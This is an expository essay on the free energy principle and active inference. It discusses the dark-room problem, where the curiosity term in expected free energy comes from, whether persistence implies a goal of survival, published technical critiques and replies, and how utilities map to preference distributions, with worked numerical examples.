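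The rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes a dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance. An animal that was optimistic only about its bodily state should be content there, yet most people would want to leave. If people also predict friends and mountain walks, what counts as optimistic depends on what each person wants, which for a hermit is a day alone. On this view, calling predictions "optimistic" brings back the desires that prediction was supposed to replace.

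They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to make the prediction false. If predictions worked by fulfilling themselves, this person should drink more. The planning agents of the last section can handle this case because they keep a forecast separate from P*. The forecast gives heavy drinking a high probability, and P* gives it a low one. But this solution needs two distributions with different roles, while the theory under attack was supposed to need only one kind of state. Whether P* is really a desire is a separate dispute.

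In the other reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent which minimises surprise over the long run must learn about its world, even if this means more surprise at first, so it has a reason to leave the room. Sun and Firestone object that "the long run" could mean a day or a lifetime, and that people also do things from which they learn little, such as replaying a favourite song or taking one last trip when they are dying. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and say that the principle is a framework for generating testable models. Their argument about curiosity is more precise than this exchange suggests, because it rests on a term in the formula for expected free energy.

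### What information is worth

The last section wrote G as risk plus ambiguity. The same quantity can take another form:

G(plan) = Σ Q(o | plan) [ −ln P*(o) ] − Σ Q(o | plan) KL[ Q(s | o, plan) || Q(s | plan) ]

The first part is the expected surprisal of the plan's outcomes under P*. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about hidden states. This second part is subtracted, so a plan that will teach the agent something gets a lower, better score. The animal choosing between sun and shade had nothing to learn because each plan was certain to succeed, so its scores of 0.325 and 1.863 were just expected surprisals.

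Suppose an agent in a dark room believes that food is equally likely to be to the left or the right outside. If it looks out, it will see one of two equally likely cues and know which side the food is on, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. If it stays in the dark, it learns nothing. Let P* give each cue and darkness a probability of 1/3. Both plans then have an expected surprisal of 1.099 nats, so they would tie without the information term. Subtracting the information gain lowers the score for looking to 0.405, while the score for staying in the dark remains 1.099. Lower scores are better, so the agent is more likely to look.

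The result depends on P*, as the table shows. In each row the two cues share equally whatever probability darkness leaves over.

| P*(darkness) | Expected surprisal of looking | G for looking | G for staying | Probability of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 0.40 |
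| 0.9 | 2.996 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

Staying in the dark scores better than leaving once P*(darkness) exceeds 0.5. Without the information term, the agent would favour staying once P*(darkness) exceeded 1/3, so the term changes the favoured plan only when P*(darkness) is between 1/3 and 1/2. Giving the agent more to learn doesn't raise the 0.5 threshold in this set-up. With a hundred possible cues, the information gain rises to 4.605 nats, but each cue's share of P* shrinks enough to cancel the increase.

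The effect is also temporary. In the row where P*(darkness) is 0.4, if the food never moves, the agent learns its location in one look. A second look would provide no information and so would score 1.204, against 0.916 for the dark, and the agent would go back inside. To keep it out, the modeller would have to change P* or keep giving the agent new things to learn.

Some papers conflate the two replies. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves the dark-room problem", but it gives the reply about models, that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to spend long periods in the dark. The information term gives an agent a different reason to leave, which would apply even if P* were flat. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) notes that an agent that minimises G without preferences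 simply seeks information.

### Where does the information term come from?

If the information term follows from minimising free energy, then every planning agent under the principle has at least a motive to find things out. Seth and colleagues say that such terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics and are not an ad hoc addition. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley reached a conclusion much less favourable to this claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), although they also co-wrote the letter with Seth.

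They start from the usual argument for G. An agent that minimises free energy must expect to follow plans that will minimise it, because otherwise it would choose other plans and would not be that kind of agent. But this requires a definition of the free energy of a plan whose observations haven't happened yet, and Millidge and colleagues show that there is more than one candidate. They think the natural one keeps the formula for variational free energy and averages it over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. Writing p̃ for the generative model with the preferences built in, and E for an average over the predicted states and observations, the two quantities are:

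FEF = E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

G = E[ ln Q(s | plan) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

G contains the agent's belief before the observation, where the FEF contains its belief after it. The average difference between these beliefs is the information gain, so G equals the FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

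In the dark room, with P* at 1/3 for each outcome, looking has a complexity of 0.693, because it changes the agent's beliefs, and an inaccuracy of 0.405. Staying has a complexity of 0 and an inaccuracy of 1.099. The FEF is the sum of complexity and inaccuracy, so it is 1.099 for both plans, and the agent has no reason to look. Information gain raises the FEF, so Millidge and colleagues describe an agent that minimises the FEF as one that pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

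The FEF is never lower than expected surprisal under P*, just as ordinary free energy is never lower than surprisal. G is normally lower than expected surprisal, and the gap grows with how much the agent would learn from a plan. When P*(darkness) is 0.4, an agent that minimises G prefers to look, although looking has an expected surprisal 0.288 nats higher than staying. Looking might be worthwhile in the long run if what the agent learned helped it reach preferred outcomes later. In the example, what it learns never helps because it goes straight back to the dark, but G is still lower for looking.

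Millidge and colleagues propose a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it prefers. It contains the same information term as G, and it becomes ordinary free energy once the agent has made its observation, so one quantity can serve for both perception and planning. They suggest one could argue that the principle requires this quantity, but they leave open which quantity, if any, it does require. They limit their conclusions to models with discrete time steps, and allow that a derivation in continuous time, the principle's original setting, might still provide a reason for curiosity.

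A common defence is that G serves a different purpose from ordinary free energy. Kiefer explains that G supplies a prior belief about which plans the agent will follow, so it uses the agent's predictions from before the observation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise says that planning emerges from placing priors over paths that minimise expected free energy. This makes the mathematics consistent but doesn't show why the prior must take this form, since an agent could have a different prior over plans and still minimise variational free energy under it.

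### Curiosity without a bonus

An agent that cares only about reward can also have a reason to look. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for going to the side with the food and 0 for going to the other side. It can expect 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it can look first without losing any reward, so looking is worth 0.5 to it. Now suppose looking would reveal only the colour of a stone, which is equally likely to be either of two colours. Looking is then worth nothing to this agent, but the plan to look still gets a credit of 0.693 nats in G.

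Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares the two kinds of agent in general. The best possible reward-seeking agent takes into account when planning that it will learn from later observations and act on what it learns. An agent that minimises G in the standard way plans as if it will not update its beliefs, so it undervalues looking. The information term partly corrects this. Wei proves a limit on how much reward such an agent can lose compared with the best one, and shows that the information term can also distract it from reward, as the stone does. On this analysis, curiosity is a useful approximation to something a perfect planner would get from its other goals. Wei remarks that the most widely accepted justification for G is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to variational free energy.

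*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that standard active inference maximises reward when the agent plans a single step ahead, knows how its actions affect its environment, makes exact inferences and has an infinitely sharp preference for reward. To maximise reward over more than one step, the agent needs a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, in which it works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation.

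### Building curiosity into the model

The most recent derivations leave variational free energy as it is and change the generative model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) multiplies the model by extra factors called epistemic priors. One raises the probability of plans that leave more future states open. Another favours states that produce clear observations, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about unknown features of the world. With these factors, ordinary variational free energy equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a penalty for departing from the original model. The 2025 version of the paper called this the Expected Free Energy Theorem.

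The result shows that planning with G can be a case of minimising variational free energy. Nuijten and colleagues say that this makes planning consistent with the free energy principle. But they chose the epistemic priors to produce G, much as a modeller chooses P* so that the agent will go to the sun. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to infer, whereas a prior is normally set before inference.

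Their experiments show what happens without the priors. In a T-shaped maze, a reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue in a side location reveals which. In a second maze, a cue reveals which of two goals is correct. The agent gains 1 for reaching the correct goal and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, provided that it keeps a control knob at the highest setting. At lower settings it may drop into a safe state that it can never leave, which gives a reward of 0.33. This state is much like a dark room, and it is the sensible choice for an agent that cannot find out which goal is correct, since guessing yields 0 on average. Each kind of agent played 200 episodes in each maze.

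| Agent | T-maze: visits the cue | T-maze: finds the reward | Second maze: visits the cue | Second maze: ends in the safe state | Second maze: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences only | 0% | 48% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |
| The same, with a correction against relying on luck | 0% | 52% | 0% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
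| Standard planning with G | 100% | 100% | 66% | 21% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0.96 |

The agents in the top row minimised variational free energy under a model that included their preferences, and never looked at the cue. In the second maze, they went to the safe state every time. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. This is true of the three versions of free energy they compared, but they did not test the ideal reward-seeker that Wei describes, which would visit the cue simply because knowing the answer leads to more reward.

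Standard planning with G did worse in the second maze because it scores fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also points out that such a score cannot represent how the agent's later actions would depend on what it observes. Curiosity doesn't always help. In a third environment, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents with epistemic priors and agents with only the correction against luck both succeeded in 89% of episodes, because they came across the key and the door as they moved around and didn't need a motive to look for them.

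*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that must also learn how their actions and sensations work. It adds four kinds of epistemic prior to the model at every time step. This is not quite enough, because ordinary free energy rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, so the paper also adds an entropy term to the free energy to correct for this.

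On the present evidence, the free energy principle does not impose curiosity as a goal. An agent can minimise variational free energy and never look out of the room, as the top row of the table shows. It becomes curious when a modeller scores its plans by G or adds priors that have the same effect. Other objectives would also make the agent leave. Kiefer discusses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses, and maximum occupancy, which favours agents that take as many different paths through the world as they can. Kiefer argues that these objectives and active inference are variations on one theme, but they give the agent different reasons to leave. Animals' leaving dark rooms is therefore not evidence for G in particular.

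Experiments are needed to test whether real animals explore as G predicts, and Seth and colleagues point out that different versions of free energy lead to different predictions. For example, suppose two places match an animal's preferences equally well on average, but each state produces steady sensations in one place and unpredictable sensations in the other. An animal that minimises G will choose the steady place because of the ambiguity term. One that minimises the free energy of the expected future, which has no such term, will have no preference between them.

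## Must anything that persists be trying to survive?

An animal that never left the dark room would starve. The animals we see have all avoided such deaths so far, so perhaps anything that persists must in some sense be trying to survive. If so, the free energy principle supplies one goal, survival, before any modeller has chosen a P*.

### From existing to staying alive

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) give a plain version of the argument in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. The argument has the following steps.

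1. A system that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states, its attracting set.
2. An observer is therefore likely to find it in one of those states and unlikely to find it elsewhere.
3. Improbable states have high surprisal, so a system that persists avoids states of high surprisal.
4. For a living thing, the improbable states are the ones that would kill it. A fish on dry land is far outside its attracting set and will soon die there.
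5. So a living thing acts as if to stay alive.

The probabilities in step 2 make up the steady-state density, the long-run probability of finding the system in each of its states. Corcoran and colleagues say, more cautiously, that organisms persist "at least for a while", and that a system can fit this description without doing any such calculation.

Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, reconstruct the reasoning at greater length, as an argument that any system which minimises its free energy will preserve its physical integrity. This makes minimising free energy sufficient for survival. They also quote Friston's claim that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist", which makes it necessary. The argument from persistence needs the second claim, because it starts from the fact that something exists. Colombo and Wright also note that the reasoning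 relies on stipulations that terms from different fields, such as adaptive value, surprisal and model evidence, mean the same thing.

### A particle on a spring

Steps 1 to 3 apply to things much simpler than a fish. Take a tiny particle on a spring in a thick liquid. The spring pulls it towards a rest point while molecules of the liquid knock it about. If x is its distance from the rest point, its movement in a short time dt is:

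dx = −kx dt + noise of strength D

Here k is the stiffness of the spring. Noise of strength D would, without the spring, increase the variance of the particle's position by 2D in each unit of time, and the particle could end up anywhere. With the spring, the inward pull and the outward scatter come into balance, and the probability of finding the particle at each position stops changing. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, give a general formula for the steady state of linear systems, in which the pull is proportional to the displacement. For the spring it yields a Gaussian density, or bell curve, centred on the rest point with variance D/k. The surprisal of each position is then:

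−ln p(x) = kx²/2D + ½ ln(2πD/k)

The slope of this curve at x is kx/D. Multiplying the slope by −D gives −kx, which is the average motion the spring produces. So the particle moves, on average, down the slope of its surprisal. Friston and colleagues give the general rule, which adds a circulating motion called solenoidal flow. That motion is absent here because a particle on a line cannot circulate.

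This result was guaranteed, because we worked out the density from the motion and then recovered the motion from the density. Any other force that kept the particle in a steady state on the line would pass the same test. The table compares four particles, all at position 2.

| Rest point | k | D | Variance | Surprisal at 2 | Slope of surprisal at 2 | Average velocity at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
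| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.919 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.112 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 8.226 | 8 | −8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.419 | −3 | 3 |

The particle in the last row "seeks" position 5 because somebody attached its spring there. The top two rows have the same spring but different amounts of noise. Adding noise, for example by stirring the liquid, flattens the density and makes position 2 less surprising, but the spring pulls just as hard, so the density doesn't describe what the particle wants.

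The particle's surprisal can also rise. If we place the first particle at its rest point, its surprisal is 0.919 nats, the lowest possible. The noise then scatters it, and its average surprisal rises to 1.419 nats. Descent on surprisal describes only the spring's pull, not the noise.

The particle has no Markov blanket, so the principle doesn't attribute beliefs to it. But steps 1 to 3 don't involve beliefs, and the particle satisfies all of them. It tends towards its rest point without aiming at it, so the argument can establish an aim only if the last two steps add something.

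One possible difference between trying to survive and merely persisting is activity. Colombo and Wright retell an imaginary example from Friston and Klaas Stephan, in which an ordinary snowflake drifts down into warm air and melts, while a snowflake with wings stays at an altitude where it remains frozen. The winged snowflake lasts because of what it does. But a snowflake buried in a glacier may outlast both, so persistence alone does not distinguish it from the winged one. The philosopher Kathryn Nave and other enactivists look for the difference in how living things continually rebuild themselves.

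### Typical deaths

The fourth step equates improbable states with deadly ones, but for Pacific salmon a deadly state can be a probable one. When they mature, they swim upriver, stop eating, spawn and die. A salmon that has reached the spawning ground typically dies soon afterwards, and a long old age at sea would be improbable. A salmon that avoids improbable states therefore swims upriver and dies. The principle may describe this journey well enough, but not as an effort to stay alive.

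Self-sacrifice raises a different difficulty. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting tears out of its body. Most workers never do this, so dying this way is an improbable state for a bee. A theorist can answer that the colony is the thing that persists, and that the sting protects it. Friston's 2019 monograph allows for this, since it describes things inside larger things and privileges no scale except the one that matters for the thing in question. But the colony then persists partly through the deaths of its bees. The mathematics can describe either the bee or the colony as a thing, and persistence alone doesn't settle whose survival the sting is for.

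Growth conflicts with the first step, since an animal that grows up does not return to its earlier states. Suppose an insect lives for 30 days as a caterpillar and 10 as a butterfly. Over its life, being a caterpillar has a probability of 0.75 and a surprisal of 0.288 nats, while being a butterfly has a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 1.386 nats. Metamorphosis therefore moves the insect to a less probable state, and it never goes back. Colombo and Wright note that many organisms undergo such abrupt transitions, although the argument for the principle describes adaptive systems as avoiding phase transitions. Ageing raises the same problem more gradually, because an old dog's usual states differ from a puppy's. A steady state might exist for a lineage of insects, since the lineage repeats its life cycle, but the argument is meant to apply to individuals.

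The most serious problem is that every organism dies. Suppose an animal has a one in 1,000 chance of dying each day, and we record daily whether it is alive or dead, including after its death. The expected shares of days alive and days dead depend on how long we keep recording.

| Length of record | Share of days alive | Surprisal of being alive | Surprisal of being dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.952 | 0.049 | 3.039 |
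| 1,000 days | 0.632 | 0.458 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 days | 0.100 | 2.303 | 0.105 |

After about 1,600 days, being dead is the more probable state. Strictly, a steady-state density is the distribution in the limit of infinite time, when the share of days alive falls to zero. If the animal tended towards its most probable long-run state, it would tend towards death.

So the density has to cover a limited period or a limited class of cases. Friston and colleagues say that for a thing to exist over a timescale, its density must not change over that timescale. The 2019 monograph requires a constant density "over sufficiently long periods of time". A theorist can stop the record at death, or can build the density from living members of a type, such as adult lizards. Both are sensible ways to describe an animal, but a density that leaves out the dead gives death a probability of zero, so the animal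 will appear to avoid death whatever it does.

A variation on the spring example shows how misleading this can be. Without the spring, many particles wander at random between two hot plates, and any particle that touches a plate burns up. Most soon do. If we look back at the few that lasted a very long time, they moved on average away from the nearer plate, and their density was highest midway between the plates. Their average motion equals −D times the slope of their surprisal, just as it did with the spring. Yet no force pushed them away from the plates. They seem to have avoided danger because we selected the ones that happened to miss it.

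Real animals have mechanisms that keep them out of danger, but we learn this by examining the animals, for instance by heating a lizard's rock and watching the lizard move away. A probability density estimated from survivors would look much the same if the survivors had only been lucky.

### Paths instead of states

A later formulation of the principle avoids the need for a steady state by assigning probabilities to whole paths. Friston and colleagues measure the improbability of a path, given its starting point, by its action, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. For the particle on a spring, leaving out terms that are the same for every path, each moment adds to the action at this rate:

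(velocity + kx)² / 4D

The rate is zero when the velocity is −kx, so the most probable path is the one the particle would take without noise. With k and D both equal to 1, a particle released at position 2 would slide along this path to 0.74 in one unit of time. Staying at position 2 for the same time would require knocks that exactly cancelled the spring, which would add 1 nat to the action.

Paths describe mortal things better than steady states do, because a path can begin with an egg and end with a dead butterfly without ever visiting the same state twice. Friston and colleagues present the treatment based on paths as the more straightforward of the two and say it leads to the same notion of a thing.

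But the change weakens the argument for survival. Suppose the spring pushes the particle away from the rest point instead of pulling it back, with a force that grows with distance. This system has no steady state. From position 2, the particle's most probable path takes it to 5.44 in one unit of time, and staying at 2 would again add 1 nat of action. A particle that moves away without limit follows its path of least action just as closely as one that stays near the rest point, and an organism's most probable path ends in death. One could reserve the word "thing" for systems whose paths stay within certain bounds, but then their persistence would be part of the definition again.

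### How often do the conditions hold?

Persistence may not justify saying that a system has beliefs, just as it may not justify saying that the system is trying to survive. The free energy principle describes a system as acting on beliefs about its surroundings only if the system has a Markov blanket and meets some further conditions. Two groups of critics have examined how often systems meet these requirements.

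Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through Friston's 2013 argument line by line. They found that the literature had defined a Markov blanket in two ways, by influence (the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary) and by the statistical independence described in the first section. They proved by counterexample that neither definition implies the other. In one example, four variables stand for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The inside and outside never act on each other directly, but the covariances they report imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the two when the boundary is held fixed.

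They also disproved the 2013 paper's central lemma, that one can always write the motion of such a system as a descent on free energy, with the internal states encoding beliefs. Even where the lemma holds, the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian ones. The 2013 paper had argued that the KL divergence between them must be zero because its slope is zero, but a slope of zero everywhere only means that the divergence is constant, and it may still be large.

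In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr wrote that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They said that the principle applies only where both kinds of blanket are present, and acknowledged that early papers had not made this explicit. They argued that a constant gap between the beliefs and the Bayesian ones does not matter, because the motion depends only on slopes, but conceded that nothing guarantees the gap is constant. They also attributed the inference to averages, saying that a belief is encoded by the expected internal state for a given state of the boundary, not by the actual internal state at any moment.

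The last point changes the theory considerably. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this newer version. But they doubt that the beliefs still belong to the inside of the system, because an average that depends only on the boundary can't carry more information about the outside than the boundary does.

Aguilera and colleagues then asked how common the required conditions are. They studied linear systems with weakly linked parts, where they could calculate everything, and found that the conditions held only in a "very narrow space of parameters". The agent and its environment had to influence each other symmetrically, which we would not expect of a living thing that takes in food and gives out waste.

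Aguilera and colleagues raised a second problem, which remains even when those conditions hold. The principle uses the average motion of a system over all the occasions when its boundary is in a given state, and this average ignores how the system got there. In simulations, a variable that followed the average motion soon drifted away from the most probable external state, which it was supposed to track. In another example, the system spirals in towards a resting state while the average motion points away from it. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do next.

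Several replies in 2022 conceded a good deal. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) agree that missing links between inside and outside do not in general produce a statistical blanket. They work out that missing links produce one exactly when certain products of two lists of numbers are zero, and argue that this condition will usually be met in large systems with local interactions, because most entries in both lists are zero. For instance, if each list has three non-zero entries in random places, the chance that none coincide is 29% for lists of ten and 99% for lists of a thousand.

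This makes blankets more plausible in large systems, but in a real system the entries are not placed at random. Two molecules on either side of a thin membrane may both interact with the same patch of it, and then the entries coincide. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic models meet their condition.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the criticisms are mathematically correct but conjectures that a formulation in terms of paths would avoid them. He adds that nobody should expect the principle to reveal much about linear systems, which he considers too dull to need it. On average they settle at a fixed point, as the particle on the spring does, whereas the principle is meant for systems that follow a moving target.

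This is a fair defence against the charge that the principle describes springs badly. But the assumptions are easiest to check in linear systems, and Aguilera and colleagues expect the conditions to be harder to meet in more complicated ones. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge an ambiguity that the critics found in how the theory describes the motion of the most probable state, but argue that the critics misinterpret the slopes and minima of surprisal and free energy.

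The principle's supporters have since become more careful. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the mathematics, recalls that when the project began, the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. In 2026 de Vries wrote that systems that maintain their integrity can be described as if they minimise free energy "under suitable assumptions", which is a narrower claim than one about everything that exists.

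None of this affects the planning agents in the earlier sections. Biehl and colleagues state that their objections do not apply to work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy. The lizard with a P* for warmth is such an agent. The critics dispute that such agents must emerge wherever something persists.

### The usual and the preferred

The literature often uses the name "steady-state density" for two different distributions. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* refers to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density", as if a system's usual states were its goals. Later it describes a modeller who writes down "a desired steady-state density" and then solves equations of motion to approximate it. The first density is a fact about a system that an observer can estimate by watching it, while the second is a P* that a modeller chooses before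 the system has done anything.

The lizard's density and its P* can differ even when nothing goes wrong. With P*(warm) = 0.9, it chose the sun with probability 0.82. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it will feel warm 78% of the time, because it sometimes picks the shade and because the sun sometimes feels cold. Its density therefore gives warmth a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.9 under P*. An observer couldn't infer P* from the density without more information, because a lizard with P*(warm) = 0.675 and a sharper choice rule, with G multiplied by 3, would behave in the same way.

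The gap widens if we shut the lizard in a shaded cage. It now feels warm only 20% of the time, and this is its steady-state density for as long as it stays there. If we inferred its goals from its usual states, we would conclude that it wants to be cold. We can test this by opening the cage. If its P*(warm) is still 0.9, it will go to the sun with probability 0.82. If its P*(warm) is 0.2, as in the cage, it will stay in the shade with probability 0.73. The lizard's time in the cage looks the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by what it does outside.

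A modeller can sometimes treat the two distributions as one. For this to work, the preferred mix of outcomes must be attainable, which P*(cold) = 0.9 was not. The agent must also have enough control to bring that mix about, and the observer must have watched for long enough under stable conditions. An engineer who builds a thermostat can meet all these requirements, and the room's usual temperature will then be close to the one on the dial. For an animal in the habitat where it evolved, its usual states may be a reasonable first guess at what it prefers. The guess is weakest for animals that are ill, trapped or starving, because their usual states may be ones they would leave if they could.

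The question hardly applies to the particle on the spring. The particle has no forecast to compare with a preference, and a P* written for it would only restate the density that the spring and the noise already produce.

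## Can every goal be written as a preference of this kind?

In the examples so far, modellers have given agents a P* for warmth, cold, one corner of a grid and a bent aluminium beam. Economists and engineers more often describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. If every utility function has a matching P*, an active inference agent can have any goal that a utility function can describe. Converting a utility function into a P* is easy, but complications arise because the agent does not use P* in the way a utility maximiser uses its utilities.

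### From utilities to probabilities

Take a finite list of outcomes, each with a finite utility U. Choose a positive number b, the scale, and set:

P*(o) = exp(b U(o)) / Σ exp(b U(o′))

The sum runs over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule for rewards in the second section was the case b = 1. Dividing ln P*(o) by b recovers the utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

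Suppose a lizard gives a sunny rock a utility of 2, a warm wall 1 and its burrow 0.

| b | P*(rock) | P*(wall) | P*(burrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The order of the outcomes is the same in every row. As b shrinks towards zero, P* becomes flat, and as b grows, nearly all the probability goes to the rock. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues describe this scale as how motivated the agent is to occupy the most rewarding states. A utility maximiser doesn't need b, because doubling all its utilities changes none of its choices. A utility function therefore doesn't determine P* unless we also choose b.

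The formula allows goals that are bad for the agent. Suppose a machine can press its own off switch, and its designer sets P*(off) = 0.99 and P*(on) = 0.01. If it is certain to succeed at either plan and can observe its state, pressing the switch has a risk of 0.010 and leaving it alone has a risk of 4.605, so the machine presses it with probability 0.99. If somebody hides the switch, the machine will look for it. The same arithmetic applies to a machine that prefers to be at the bottom of a furnace. Such machines forecast, plan and act like any other active inference agent, and their preferences are coherent, but they won't last. The argument from persistence in the last section therefore suggests that few old machines will be of this kind, though it gives no reason to think that nobody can build one.

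### The complete class theorem

A modeller can thus write down any utility function over a finite list. Friston has also appealed to a theorem from statistics that seems to go further, because it starts from behaviour instead of stated utilities.

The theorem concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose someone hears a weather forecast that is right nine times out of ten, on both wet and dry days, then decides whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has a loss of 1, as does carrying the umbrella on a dry day, and the other two outcomes have a loss of 0. There are four rules that don't involve tossing a coin.

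| Rule | Average cost on wet days | Average cost on dry days | Best when the prior probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 or more |
| Follow the forecast | 0.1 | 0.1 | between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Never take it | 1 | 0 | 0.1 or less |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 | never |

One rule dominates another if its loss is no greater in any state of the world and smaller in at least one. Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. No rule dominates any of the first three, so statisticians call them admissible. Each has the lowest expected loss under some prior.

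The complete class theorem generalises this pattern. *On Experiments* (2025) states that a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss under some prior. This equivalence holds only under certain conditions. Abraham Wald, who founded this branch of statistics in the 1940s, showed that for any procedure, some Bayesian procedure does at least as well in every state. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), he had to assume a compact set of possible states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) and a strong form of continuity for the losses. Without such conditions, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, estimating the centre of a bell curve by the average of the data is admissible for squared error, although no proper prior makes it optimal. A rule can also minimise expected loss under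 some prior without being admissible. A prior that rules out rain gives no weight to what happens on wet days, so it can make a dominated rule look optimal.

In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) propose replacing cost functions with prior beliefs. They connect this proposal in two ways to the theorem, which they cite in a 1981 version by the statistician Lawrence Brown. First, they take the best policy for some cost function and give the agent a prior belief that its situation will change as it would under that policy. The agent then acts to make its observations fit this belief, so it behaves as it would under the policy. This works for any policy, but someone has to find the best one beforehand.

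In the second scheme the prior covers only the final state, and the agent infers how to get there. Friston and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent believes it will end up parked at the right spot, and infers that it must first drive away from it. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* concludes more generally that one can treat a cost function as a prior, since it is a fixed attribute of an agent.

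### One umbrella, two agents

*What is value* notes that different pairs of prior and cost function can explain the same decision. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella before hearing any forecast. It may think that rain has a probability of 0.8 and assign a cost of 1 both to getting wet and to carrying the umbrella for nothing. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and taking it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Or it may think that rain has a probability of only 0.2 but assign a cost of 4 to getting wet and 0.25 to carrying the umbrella for nothing. The expected costs are then the same, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for leaving it and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for taking it.

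A forecast doesn't make the two agents choose differently. If it predicts a dry day, both multiply the loss from leaving the umbrella by 0.1 and the loss from taking it by 0.9. The results are 0.08 and 0.18, so both leave it at home. They would agree after any other evidence about the weather too, because the choice depends only on the products 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence changes these by the same factors for both agents.

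An observer can tell the two agents apart by learning their beliefs in some other way. Suppose both agents accept that a garden sprinkler will come on with probability 0.3. The first leaves its umbrella behind because its threshold for taking one is a 0.5 probability of getting wet. The second takes its umbrella because its threshold is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.059. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses thresholds like these. An observer who knows the correct probabilities, and watches a decision maker who uses them, can estimate the threshold as precisely as they like if enough of the cases fall close to it. If the decision maker is never uncertain, the observer cannot learn the threshold from its choices.

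The example also shows what can go wrong when we absorb costs into beliefs. If we gave the second agent equal costs and raised its probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8, it would make the same decisions about umbrellas. But if 0.2 was about right, it would lose money betting on the weather. Friston's schemes change beliefs about the agent's own future instead of the weather, but an agent that has to plan still needs a separate forecast.

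### What the theorem does not show

When the losses are fixed, some behaviour is not optimal under any prior, although people sometimes summarise the theorem as saying that any behaviour is optimal under some prior. In the table, doing the opposite of the forecast is not optimal under any prior, because following the forecast is better for every possible probability of rain.

*What is value* states the theorem with both the prior and the cost function free, so that any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of them. This is true, but if we can choose the costs, the rule doesn't need to be admissible. For example, we can make the contrary person optimal by assigning a cost of 1 to staying dry under an umbrella and 1 to walking in sunshine without one. More simply, we can set every cost to zero, which makes every rule optimal without any need for Wald's theorem.

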